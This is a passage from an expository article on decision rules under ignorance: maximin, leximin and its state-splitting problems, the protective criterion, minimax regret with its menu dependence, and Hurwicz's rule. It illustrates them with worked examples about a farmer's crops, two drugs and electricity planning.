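Sunstein has long supported maximin under ignorance, with growing reservations. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he called it an appealing rule whenever people face uncertainty, especially when the outcomes are extremely bad. In *Maximin* (2019), he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive in some circumstances. In several of these, the worst outcome is so likely or so bad that ordinary cost–benefit analysis might already recommend eliminating it. Maximin has a distinct role only when the probabilities are unknown.

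In his 2024 article, Sunstein considers the charge that the defence is trivial. If paying $1 would remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, everyone should pay it, and nobody needs a theory to see why. In real disputes, avoiding the worst case usually means giving up a great deal or creating other dangers, and the agent then cares about what is given up. Sunstein concludes that the interesting question is whether to follow maximin when it requires a large sacrifice. Rawls's conditions don't answer this question because they exclude such cases.

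Economists have also charged that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. A risk-averse person might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. A more risk-averse person would settle for $20, and an infinitely risk-averse one would settle for a single dollar, even if the chance of winning $100 rose to 99.9999%. The economist Richard Musgrave objected that real people would accept a somewhat lower guaranteed minimum in return for larger possible gains.

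Sunstein rejects this charge because nobody can measure risk aversion without probabilities. He imagines an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Whether someone agrees to draw may show how confident that person feels, but not what is in the urn. Sunstein remarks that his two Labradors also make choices from which an economist could infer probabilities, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the chances.

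His reply succeeds only against critics who accept that a rational agent can lack probabilities, and Sunstein himself thinks complete ignorance is rare. Rawls had an answer that doesn't depend on ignorance. A person can have good reason to protect something vital without being timid in general, as people do when they insure their homes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a keen gambler has reason not to risk being born into a society that forbids gambling. But this answer requires a safe option, so it doesn't help someone whose options are all dangerous.

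For Sunstein, whether maximin is worth following depends on how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and on what the agent loses by avoiding it. He compares an option whose best and worst outcomes are 10 and −5 with one whose best and worst are 15 and −6. Maximin selects the first, which is a poor choice if the step from −5 to −6 is trivial and the step from 10 to 15 is valuable, but a good one if −6 means death and −5 doesn't. The agent can often judge this without probabilities, but must know how much better one outcome is than another, whereas maximin was originally attractive because it required only a ranking of outcomes.

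Sunstein's questions help the farmer but not the patient. When two options have roughly equal worst cases and one has a far better best case, Sunstein recommends that one. This favours planting over leaving the field bare, with or without the loss of the seed. The patient's two drugs have the same best outcome and the same worst, so the questions give no reason to choose one over the other.

Maximin also has worse results when an agent applies it to many dangers in turn. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards that could each be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities. It faces as many others that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of occurring. It can eliminate any hazard, but only at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the potential catastrophes, and removing even one of them might leave nothing for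 the harms that are almost certain to happen. Hansson writes that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness", and it does so here because each purchase looks prudent by itself but together they leave the society poor and exposed.

Maximin still fails when it is applied to the whole budget at once. Suppose a society faces 20 potential catastrophes, any one of which would destroy it, and can afford to eliminate 15. Every spending plan leaves at least five of the catastrophes possible, so all the plans have the same worst case, and maximin ranks eliminating 15 catastrophes no higher than eliminating one.

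## Leximin: comparing the next-worst outcomes

Maximin can't distinguish a plan that eliminates 15 of a society's 20 potential catastrophes from a plan that eliminates one, because it compares only the worst outcomes. If two acts' worst outcomes are equally bad, leximin (short for "lexicographic maximin") compares their second-worst outcomes, then their third-worst, and stops at the first difference, as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter in which they differ. Gustafsson credits the rule to a 1970 book by the economist Amartya Sen, who used it to compare societies by the welfare of their worst-off members, then of their next worst-off.

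Suppose exactly one of the 20 catastrophes is on its way and nobody knows which, so there are 20 possible states. Eliminating 15 catastrophes leaves five states in which the society is destroyed, and eliminating one leaves 19. The two plans tie on their five worst outcomes. In the sixth-worst, the society survives only under the first plan, so leximin selects that plan.

### Sorting the outcomes

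To apply leximin, the agent lists each act's outcomes from worst to best. Write *a*₁ ≤ *a*₂ ≤ … ≤ *a*ₙ for the sorted utilities of act *a*, and likewise for act *b*. Leximin ranks *a* above *b* if there is a position *k* such that

*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ for every *i* < *k*, and *a*ₖ > *b*ₖ.

If the sorted lists are identical, the acts tie. The farmer's three acts sort as follows:

| Act | Worst | Second-worst | Best |
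|---|---|---|---|
| A (melons) | −100 | 10 | 90 |
| B (potatoes) | −100 | 40 | 50 |
| C (bare field) | −100 | 0 | 0 |

The worst outcomes of all three options are equally bad. Potatoes have a better second-worst outcome than melons, and melons have a better one than the bare field, so leximin selects potatoes and ranks the bare field last.

The bare field loses because leximin satisfies the strong form of statewise dominance, under which an act that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some state always ranks higher. Leximin satisfies this because raising one entry in a row raises the value at one or more positions in the sorted list and lowers none.

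Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) do not think maximin needs this repair. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, they distinguish rational choice, where an agent looks for the best act, from cautious choice, where the agent tries to avoid disaster, and they see nothing wrong with a cautious agent choosing a dominated act. But leximin never accepts a worse worst case than maximin does. A farmer who plants potatoes is just as cautious about floods as one who plants nothing, and has something to harvest if no flood comes.

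Leximin also chooses between acts when neither dominates the other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance, and identifies the hard part as choosing among undominated acts, such as planting melons or potatoes. Leximin selects potatoes because they earn 40 in a cool summer and melons earn 10, and it would still select them if melons earned 9,000 in a hot summer. Once the crops tie in the flood, leximin decides by the cool summer alone, just as maximin decided by the flood alone. A farmer who only wanted to avoid the bare field could eliminate the dominated acts and then apply maximin, which would leave the two crops tied.

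Leximin changes nothing for the patient, because drugs D and E both sort to (−100, 50, 50) and so tie in every position. The only important difference between them is that D's fatal state is rare and E's is common, but sorting discards which state each outcome came from.

### Maskin's argument for leximin

Besides satisfying dominance, leximin has the advantage of requiring only a ranking of outcomes, as maximin does. It can also still rank acts when a shared disaster makes them all tie under maximin. Adding an asteroid strike to the farmer's table adds the same entry to every row, and a shared entry never changes which of two sorted lists ranks higher.

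The economist Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, showed that properties like these single out the rule. He assumed that outcomes come in infinitely many grades of goodness, and he imposed these conditions:

- The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of acts, which doesn't change when other acts become available.
- The ranking respects the strong form of dominance.
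- The labels of the states and acts make no difference.
- Adding a state in which all the acts do equally well makes no difference.
- Only the order of the outcomes matters, and not the distances between them (ordinality).

Only leximin and leximax meet all five conditions. Leximax compares the best outcomes first, then the second-best, and so on. Maskin excluded it with a sixth condition, weak pessimism, which requires only that in at least one decision the agent choose an act whose best outcome is worse than that of an act it rejects.

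Such mild pessimism leads to so cautious a rule mainly because the agent can only rank outcomes. Suppose one act yields 100 or 0 and another yields 50 or 40. The first act has the best and the worst of the four outcomes, and the second has the two in between. An agent who can only rank outcomes must make the same choice whenever two acts follow this pattern. The agent can't be indifferent, because indifference between (100, 0) and (50, 40) would also require indifference between (100, 0) and (50, 45), and hence between (50, 40) and (50, 45), although (50, 45) dominates. So the agent must either always choose the narrower range, which leads to leximin, or always choose the wider one, which leads to leximax.

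By the same argument, ordinality requires an agent who takes (50, 40) over (100, 0) to take (2, 1) over (100, 0) as well. Rawls used a similar choice between lotteries to show maximin going wrong. Ordinality is reasonable if the agent can't say how much better one outcome is than another, but most people can say that the difference between 100 and 2 is much greater than the difference between 2 and 1.

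For agents who can make such comparisons, Maskin obtained a very different result from similar conditions. He kept the first four but replaced ordinality and pessimism with the requirements that small changes in payoffs never cause a jump in the ranking and that the choice of utility scale not affect it. Only Laplace's rule, which averages the payoffs and selects melons, satisfies all these conditions. The disagreement between leximin and Laplace's rule about the two crops therefore depends largely on whether the farmer may consider how much more melons earn in a hot summer.

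Maskin could also drop the assumption about infinitely many grades by adding a weak version of invariance to state splitting. This version applies only when no outcome of one act is exactly as good as an outcome of the other. Leximin satisfies it because the worst outcomes of such acts always differ, so the comparison ends at the first step. But when the worst outcomes are equal, splitting a state can reverse leximin's ranking.

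### Splitting a state reverses the ranking

Consider two acts that each lead to catastrophe in a different state:

| Act | s1 | s2 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −100 | 50 | −100, 50 |
| Y | 30 | −100 | −100, 30 |

Leximin selects X, because 50 is more than 30. Now describe the first state as two, for instance by noting whether it occurs on a weekday or at the weekend:

| Act | s1, weekday | s1, weekend | s2 | Sorted |
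|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −100 | −100 | 50 | −100, −100, 50 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | −100 | −100, 30, 30 |

Leximin now selects Y, although nothing about the acts or the world has changed. If the second state were split as well, leximin would select X again.

In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016), the computer scientist Ilan Nehama describes Alice, who wants to meet Bob at a concert but doesn't know whether he will go to hear Bach or Stravinsky. Meeting him at the Bach concert is worth 2 to her, meeting him at the Stravinsky concert is worth 1, and missing him is worth 0. Sorted from worst to best, her payoffs are (0, 2) if she goes to Bach and (0, 1) if she goes to Stravinsky, so leximin selects Bach. Then she realizes that if Bob prefers Stravinsky, she doesn't know which of two football teams he supports. This splits the Stravinsky state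 into two. The payoffs become (0, 0, 2) for Bach and (0, 1, 1) for Stravinsky, so leximin now selects Stravinsky. Bob's football team has no bearing on where he will be, and Nehama concludes that a rule whose choice depends on it is ill-defined.

The reversal happens because leximin favors the option with fewer catastrophic states when the worst outcomes tie. The number of states used to describe a catastrophe therefore works like an unstated probability. If doctors divide the common gene variant into two subtypes, drug E has two fatal states and drug D has one, so leximin selects D. If they divide the rare variant instead, D has two and E has one, so leximin selects E, which kills half of those who take it.

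The doctors could make the count meaningful by dividing the states until they are all equally likely, but they would need to know the probabilities, which leximin was supposed to work without. With a million equally likely states, D would be fatal in one and E in about 500,000, and leximin would select D for a good reason. The society with 20 potential catastrophes would also need probabilities to make its count meaningful. If it had to choose between eliminating 15 remote dangers and 14 likely ones, leximin would select the 15, unless somebody divided the list differently.

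Counting also requires a finite list. A flood can rise to any height, and if the table had a separate state for each height, there might be no second-worst outcome to compare.

### Two rules that survive splitting

Nehama proposes breaking maximin's ties by comparing the best outcomes instead. Duplicating a state changes neither the worst outcome nor the best, so this rule is invariant. He proves that no other refinement of maximin breaks more ties while remaining invariant, treating all states alike and never ranking an act below one it dominates. For the farmer, the rule selects melons, which can earn 90. But it ignores everything between the extremes. If a second variety of melon earned the same as the first in a flood and a hot summer but lost 90 in a cool one, the rule would rank the two varieties equal. It therefore still violates the strong form of dominance. It also ranks the two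 drugs equal, since both have a best outcome of 50.

Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, studied the protective criterion, which is invariant and respects strong dominance. To compare two acts, it ignores the states in which they do equally well and applies maximin to the rest. Potatoes and the bare field do equally badly in a flood, so the comparison is between 40 and 0, and potatoes win. A dominating act always wins, because it is better in every state that remains. Splitting a state has no effect, because repeating a state never changes the worst remaining outcome, so X and Y tie at −100 under either description.

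Fortemps and Pirlot prove in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (2004) that this criterion is equivalent to a test that makes its appeal easier to see. One act beats another if it yields more in some state and, wherever it yields less, it still yields more than the other act does in that first state. Potatoes beat melons by 40 to 10 in a cool summer. In a hot summer potatoes earn only 50 and melons earn 90, but 50 is still more than the 10 that melons earn in the cool summer.

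Unfortunately, the protective criterion isn't transitive. Fortemps and Pirlot give an example with three acts, shown here with the payoffs multiplied by ten:

| Act | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 4 |

P and Q differ in both states and have the same worst outcome, 4, so they tie. Q and R tie for the same reason. But P and R differ only in s1, where P yields 8 and R yields 5, so P beats R. An agent willing to swap between tied acts could trade P for Q and then Q for R, ending up with an act that P dominates. Leximin avoids this by ranking P first and tying the other two, but it has to give up invariance. Gustafsson proves that no rule can meet all the plausible conditions at once.

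### Only exact ties

All of these rules refine maximin, so they can depart from it only when the worst outcomes are exactly equal. The lost seed that made maximin select the bare field therefore makes these rules select it too, however little the seed is worth. If losing the seed makes a flood worse by 0.01, the sorted outcomes are (−100.01, 40, 50) for potatoes and (−100, 0, 0) for the bare field, and leximin selects the bare field without comparing the harvests. The protective criterion also selects the bare field, because the acts now differ in a flood.

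Mosquera and colleagues list continuity among the properties that maximin has and leximin lacks. Their condition concerns payoffs, whereas Harsanyi's concerned probabilities. Leximin ranks the bare field first if there is any extra loss in a flood, however small, but last if there is none. Maximin also selects the bare field when there is an extra loss, but it still permits the bare field when there is none, so the change is less abrupt.

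The obvious remedy, treating payoffs as equal if they are close enough, can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose differences of less than 1 don't count, and the agent is comparing the acts (−100, 0), (−100.6, 10) and (−101.2, 20). The second beats the first, because their worst outcomes count as equal and 10 is more than 0. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the worst outcomes of the first and third differ by 1.2, so the first beats the third. Rounding payoffs to the nearest whole number prevents the circle, but then −100.6 counts as equal to −101.4 and not to −100.4, which is closer.

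Leximin's dependence on exact ties is a problem when people have to estimate the payoffs. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) applies leximin to predictive models, with the aim of minimizing the highest error rate for any group of people, then the second-highest, and so on. The paper found that even a tiny mistake in estimating the highest rate can make the later rates much worse. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, trace this to the usual step-by-step method, which fixes the worst value before it improves the next. If each step is only approximately right, the final answer can be far from the true one, however small the error. They also prove that this can't happen when the possible payoff lists form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape such as the set of all mixtures of a finite number of acts. That result covers errors in the calculation but not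 in the payoffs themselves, so a farmer who overestimates the flood loss from potatoes by 0.01 will still rank them below the bare field.

Abernethy and colleagues also study a smoother method, which gives each act the score

exp(−*cx*₁) + exp(−*cx*₂) + … + exp(−*cx*ₙ),

where the *x*'s are its payoffs, and selects the act with the lowest score. The larger the number *c*, the more the worst payoff dominates the sum. As *c* grows, the choice approaches leximin's, provided that small errors don't upset the step-by-step method. With a moderate *c*, a slightly worse catastrophe no longer settles everything. If potatoes are worse by 0.01 in a flood, the farmer still plants them when *c* is 0.05, but leaves the field bare when *c* is 0.1. The farmer has to choose *c*, though, and has to know the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Each state also adds its own term to the sum, so describing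 the flood as two states still doubles its weight.

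## Minimax regret: comparing each action with the best available

Leximin does not help a farmer who would lose a little seed in a flood, because it differs from maximin only when the worst outcomes are exactly equal. Minimax regret instead compares the acts within each state. The outcome of a flood is about the same whichever crop the farmer chooses, so the flood has almost no influence on the decision.

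### Regret in each state

The regret of an act in a given state is the best payoff that any available act would have earned there, minus the payoff of the act itself. In symbols,

*r*(*a*, *s*) = [ max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) ] − *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *b* ranges over all the available acts. Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954), he preferred the word "loss" because he thought "regret" was charged with emotion and wrongly suggested that the agent always learns afterwards which act would have been best. An agent can calculate regrets before choosing and never learn which state was true.

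In the farmer's table, the best available payoffs are −100 in a flood, 90 in a hot summer and 40 in a cool one. Subtracting each act's payoffs from these gives its regrets:

| Act | Flood | Hot summer | Cool summer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (melons) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B (potatoes) | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| C (bare field) | 0 | 90 | 40 | 90 |

Minimax regret selects melons and ranks the bare field last. The flood doesn't affect this ranking because every act has zero regret there, and the same would be true of an asteroid strike. Counting the lost seed, which made maximin and leximin select the bare field, doesn't change the ranking either. It gives both crops a regret of 1 in a flood, but the largest regrets are still 30 for melons, 40 for the other crop and 90 for the bare field.

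Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give public planners a reason to use regret, which is that it isn't affected by costs their choice can't change. Suppose planners are deciding how much electricity-generating capacity Britain needs, and in some possible futures many homes use hydrogen for heating. The cost of the hydrogen network doesn't depend on the capacity they choose. It could still determine which future is the most expensive, and therefore which capacity minimax cost selects, but it has no effect on regret. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under minimax cost (0.343).

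Minimax regret also limits how much a decision-maker gives up in other scenarios to protect against the worst case. In Sniedovich's example of the public facility, it ranks the $6 million project above the $12 million one, because the more expensive project saves little in the worst scenario and costs far more in the others.

Unlike maximin and leximin, minimax regret takes account of how much better one outcome is than another. The farmer chooses melons because their largest regret is 30, while the largest for potatoes is 40. If melons earned 79 in a hot summer, the largest regret for potatoes would fall to 29, and the farmer would choose potatoes.

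Splitting a state into two never changes the ranking, because it only repeats a column of regrets. Minimax regret therefore avoids leximin's reversals, but like maximin it violates the strong form of dominance. A second variety of melon that earned 85 in a hot summer and otherwise matched the first would also have a largest regret of 30, so the two would tie. Savage dealt with such ties by adding a principle that excludes dominated acts.

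### Catastrophes that the agent could have avoided

A catastrophe drops out only if the agent can do nothing about it. Each of the patient's drugs is fatal in a state where the other would have cured her, so the regrets are large:

| | s1 (rare variant) | s2 (common variant) | s3 (neither) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| E | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The drugs still tie under minimax regret, and a small change can still break the tie, as it could under maximin. The payment that E's maker offered to bereaved families would lower E's largest regret to 149, and minimax regret would then select E, even though it kills half of those who take it.

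Savage himself described a milder case, in which someone is offered an even-money bet that cars with internal combustion engines will be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet has a regret of 1 if the cars survive, and refusing it has a regret of 1 if they become obsolete. When it allows randomizing, minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although Savage expected his readers in the 1950s to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

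Minimax regret doesn't help the society with 20 potential catastrophes either. Suppose, as before, that exactly one is coming. Suppose also that survival is worth the same under every spending plan and that each catastrophe can be eliminated by at least one plan. Every plan then leaves some state in which the society is destroyed although another plan would have saved it, so all the plans have the same largest regret. Leximin could at least favor the plans that leave fewer such states.

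Where separate catastrophes don't tie exactly, the rule can give an answer that doesn't depend on how likely each one is. In Harsanyi's example, suppose death is worth −100, the poor job 10 and the excellent job 50. If the only danger is a plane crash, Chicago's largest regret is 110 and New York's is 40, so the rule recommends staying in New York, as maximin does. If a fatal accident in New York is also possible, New York's largest regret rises to 150, because someone who had gone to Chicago would be alive and have the excellent job, and the rule recommends Chicago. Chicago may well be the better choice, but the rule would recommend it even if the flight were far more dangerous than New York's streets.

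### Paying to find out

Maximin can discourage an agent from learning, as when it stops the farmer from paying 1 for a perfect forecast. Buying the forecast and then planting the best crop for the coming year yields (−101, 89, 39), which has a regret of 1 in every state. Planting melons without a forecast has a maximum regret of 30, so minimax regret recommends buying the forecast at any price below 30.

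Savage regarded such cases as decisive against maximin, which he called "utterly untenable for statistics". He imagined a man who suspects his ladder is defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1, while using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it isn't.

| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it | −1 | −1 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 |

Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and catches 99% of defective ones. If the man uses the ladder only when it passes, his average payoff is −1.09 when the ladder is defective and 1 when it is sound. Under maximin, he should still replace the ladder untested, because the worst payoff from doing so is −1, which is better than −1.09. Under minimax regret, he should follow the test, because its largest regret is 0.09, compared with 2 for replacing the ladder untested.

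A guessing game of Savage's shows how a payoff that the agent can't influence can make evidence seem worthless. There are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and the player must say which kind the odd coin is. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Maximin recommends always guessing "penny" without looking, since that guarantees a payoff of at least −10, and no strategy can guarantee more. The tax and the bonus don't affect regret. Guessing by the toss of a fair coin has an expected regret of 4. Looking at a coin chosen at random, and guessing that the odd one is of the other kind, is wrong a third of the time and has an expected regret of 3⅔, so minimax regret recommends looking.

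In 1954 the economists Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak used a betting game as an argument against Hurwicz's rule, which scores an act by its best and worst outcomes. In the game, which appears in Patrick Suppes's *Review of Thrall, Combs, Davis, eds., Decision Processes*, the player sees an odd number of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then bets on the next toss. Suppose a correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one nothing. If the coin is fair, no strategy wins more than half the time, so the worst case is 0.5 however many tosses the player has seen. Maximin therefore gives no reason to watch the tosses. Hurwicz's rule gives a reason to watch one toss but no more, because betting on the side that came up more often has a best case of 1 and a worst case of 0.5 whether the player has seen one toss or 101.

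The largest expected regret falls as the player sees more tosses. A player who ignores the tosses can't get it below 0.5. Betting on the side that came up in a single toss lowers it to 0.125, and betting with the majority of three tosses lowers it to about 0.087.

Savage thought easily obtained evidence was also the best argument for using the rule. When evidence makes the largest possible regret small, an agent can answer any critic by pointing out how little there is to lose. He didn't think anyone could defend the rule in every case. His argument doesn't cover the patient, who faces a regret of 150 unless she can find out which variant she has.

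### When the data make no difference

Economists have found a similar problem in using evidence to choose public policies and medical treatments. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) consider a policy maker who must decide what share of a population should receive a new policy. The data are noisy, and even an unlimited amount might not show whether the policy works. In their main example, other countries have tried the policy, but its effect at home may differ.

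They prove that, under a broad condition, maximin permits the policy maker to keep the status quo whatever the data show. The condition is that the status quo can do as badly in states where the new policy offers no improvement as it can in any other state. In those states, no way of using the data can do better than keeping the status quo, so no strategy can have a better worst case. In the example with other countries, maximin recommends never adopting the policy, which is paralysis by inaction. If both the new policy and the status quo could turn out arbitrarily badly, maximin typically ranks every way of using the data equally.

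Dominance can't narrow the choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their setting no strategy dominates any other, even an eccentric one, if some range of possible results would leave open whether the policy is beneficial.

Minimax regret does use the data, but it doesn't always select a single strategy. In the example, let *k* be the most by which the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country, and let σ be the standard error of that country's estimate. If *k* is less than about 1.25σ, the rule recommends adopting the policy for everyone when a weighted average of the countries' estimates is positive, and for nobody when it is negative. If *k* is larger, infinitely many strategies are optimal. One of them compares the most similar country's estimate, *Y*, with a cutoff, ρ. Nobody gets the policy if *Y* is below −ρ, everyone does if *Y* is above ρ, and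 a share (*Y* + ρ)/(2ρ) of the population does in between. Another sets the share with a smooth curve, and the two can recommend quite different shares for the same estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the strategy that splits the population least often, since governments may be reluctant to give a policy to only some people.

The economist Charles Manski recommends minimax regret for medical decisions in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Doctors commonly adopt a new treatment only if it passes a statistical test in a trial. By convention, the test allows a 5% chance of adopting a treatment no better than the old one, and a 10–20% chance of missing a better one. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov argued in 2016 that nothing in the theory of testing justifies these numbers, and that the test doesn't account for how much patients lose from each mistake.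 Expected regret multiplies the chance of choosing the worse treatment by the size of the loss, so a 10% chance of losing 5 counts the same as a 50% chance of losing 1. Manski takes the same approach to climate policy, where nobody knows whether moderate or aggressive cuts in emissions would do more good. Computer scientists also use regret to judge a sequence of choices and as an objective in training AI systems.

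Minimax regret doesn't always respond to relevant evidence. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) proved that for every payoff table with at least three states, one can design an experiment that the rule gives the agent no reason to pay for, even though the result is relevant. He also found a case in which this happens under minimax regret but not under maximin.

A change to the drug example shows that minimax regret can give no value to useful evidence. Suppose that E has side effects, so people with neither gene variant get 40 from it and 50 from D. A test can reveal whether a patient has neither variant, but not which variant the others have. Patients with neither could then take D and avoid the side effects. But a patient with one of the variants could still take the wrong drug, so the largest regret remains 150, and minimax regret gives patients no reason to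 pay for the test.

Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replied that Parmigiani's result is less damaging than it looks. In some problems no experiment has any value under maximin, but there is always a possible experiment that a follower of minimax regret would pay for. In the drug example, a test that identified the variant would be one. Sadler also observed that people who use probabilities decline some relevant experiments too. A patient who knows how rare D's fatal variant is would take D whatever the weaker test showed, so she wouldn't pay for the test either. But a patient with a strong family history of the variant might take E if she weren't tested, and this would give her a reason to pay for the test that has no effect under minimax regret.

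Sadler's reply limits Parmigiani's result but does not refute it. Montiel Olea and colleagues judge that ignoring evidence is the more serious problem for maximin in realistic decisions, and they cite a series of treatment problems in which minimax regret gives sensible answers.

### An option that nobody takes

The main objection to minimax regret is menu dependence. Suppose that the farmer could also borrow money to grow lettuce (F), which pays 100 in a cool summer but leads to ruin in a hot one. Its payoffs are (−100, −100, 100). The best payoff in a cool summer rises from 40 to 100, and the regrets change:

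| Act | Flood | Hot summer | Cool summer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (melons) | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B (potatoes) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| C (bare field) | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| F (lettuce) | 0 | 190 | 0 | 190 |

Adding lettuce as an option makes the farmer plant potatoes instead of melons, even though lettuce itself ranks last. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of reversal. Savage compared it to a customer telling a butcher that, since he has geese, she will have a duck instead of a chicken.

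Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that adding a dominated act cannot have this effect, because it never raises the best payoff in any state and so never changes anyone's regrets. Lettuce changes the farmer's regrets because it would be the best crop in a cool summer. Dominated options can still influence real shoppers. In one experiment the paper describes, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6, but 46% of another group chose it when the offer also included an ugly pen.

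Menu dependence can also make choices circular. When only two acts are available, minimax regret selects the one with the larger advantage over the other in any single state. Suppose three acts have payoffs of (0, 10, 20), (10, 20, 0) and (20, 0, 10) across three states. The first beats the second by 20 in the third state and loses by only 10 in each of the others, so the rule selects the first. For the same reason, it selects the second over the third and the third over the first.

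Savage answered that minimax regret is a rule of thumb for situations in which "best" has no clear meaning, and isn't meant to identify the best act. It can work as a compromise. A banquet committee about to order chicken might learn that goose is also available and reasonably settle on duck.

The farmer's choice can be read in the same way. Imagine three advisers, each certain of a different state. The one who expects a flood doesn't care what the farmer plants. Before lettuce is available, the adviser who expects a cool summer loses 30 if the farmer plants melons, and the one who expects a hot summer loses 40 if the farmer plants potatoes, so melons are the fairer compromise. Once lettuce is available, the adviser who expects a cool summer loses 90 from melons and 60 from potatoes, so potatoes become fairer. On this view, an agent with no probabilities has to compromise between the states,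 and the fairest compromise depends on which actions are available. The economist Klaus Nehring developed the idea of compromise into a different rule.

This defence explains why the menu might matter, but not why every option on it should count. The adviser who expects a cool summer measures his loss against lettuce, which would mean a loss of 190 for the adviser who expects a hot summer. A committee might reasonably say that the first adviser has no claim to a crop it would never agree to plant.

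Someone who wants a particular decision can also exploit menu dependence. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option with suitable costs. A seed-potato merchant could therefore profit from offering the farmer lettuce without expecting to sell any. In an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, a planner who can choose any combination builds only Y. If Z is withdrawn, the planner builds X as well, so the firm behind X would have a reason to want Z withdrawn.

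An agent who wants to use regret without probabilities has to accept menu dependence, even with a more complicated formula. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets is either menu-dependent or equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

### Which scenarios decide

Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", when deciding each year which improvements to the electricity network to begin. Planners like the rule because they don't have to defend a probability for each possible future, but they still have to choose which futures to include, and a few of these can determine the decision.

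Suppose planners are choosing how many gigawatts of generating capacity to build, and each gigawatt too many or too few costs the same. They consider five levels of demand: 40, 50, 52, 55 and 60 gigawatts. Minimax regret selects 50, halfway between the lowest and the highest. Deleting the three middle scenarios would not change the answer, but adding one with a demand of 80 would raise it to 60.

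Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If planners are choosing *n* continuous quantities and the costs meet certain conditions, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the choice, no matter how many the planners consider. The result also holds for minimax cost. Planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an equally arbitrary decision about which extreme scenarios to include.

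Statisticians met a related problem when estimating a coin's chance of heads, with squared error as the loss. Savage reports that, after 100,000 tosses, the minimax-regret estimate does better than the plain proportion of heads only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half, and even then by less than 1%. Most people would therefore use the plain proportion unless they had good reason to think the coin almost fair.

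The advice also depends on whether planners consider projects separately or together. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two identical projects each cost 3 in the first scenario and nothing in the second. Not building a project costs nothing in the first scenario and 4 in the second. A planner who considers each project separately builds both, since 3 is less than 4. A planner who considers them together builds only one, since that costs at most 4, while building both could cost 6 and building neither could cost 8.

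To make the choice depend less on extreme scenarios, Anderson and Zachary propose that planners identify a few core scenarios and assume that each extreme scenario is no more likely than the core scenario it is based on. The planners would then choose the action with the smallest maximum expected regret across all probabilities that fit this assumption. If they assume that a demand of 80 gigawatts is no more likely than a demand of 60, they build 55 gigawatts instead of 60.

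## Hurwicz's rule: weighing the worst outcome against the best

Under minimax regret, the farmer switched from melons to potatoes once lettuce was available. Hurwicz's rule can't cause a switch like that, because it scores each act only by its own outcomes. It is less cautious than maximin because it gives some weight to each act's best outcome as well as its worst.

### Between pessimism and optimism

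The agent first picks an optimism weight, λ, between 0 and 1. The Hurwicz score of an act *a* is

*H*(*a*) = λ × (best outcome of *a*) + (1 − λ) × (worst outcome of *a*),

and the rule selects the act with the highest score. A weight of 0 gives maximin. A weight of 1 gives maximax, the boldest of the rules, which selects the act whose best outcome is best.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tells the history in a 2020 blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. According to Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), Hurwicz found Wald's rule too cautious and thought it unreasonable to ignore every outcome except the worst. Hurwicz took the weight to measure how optimistic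 the agent is.

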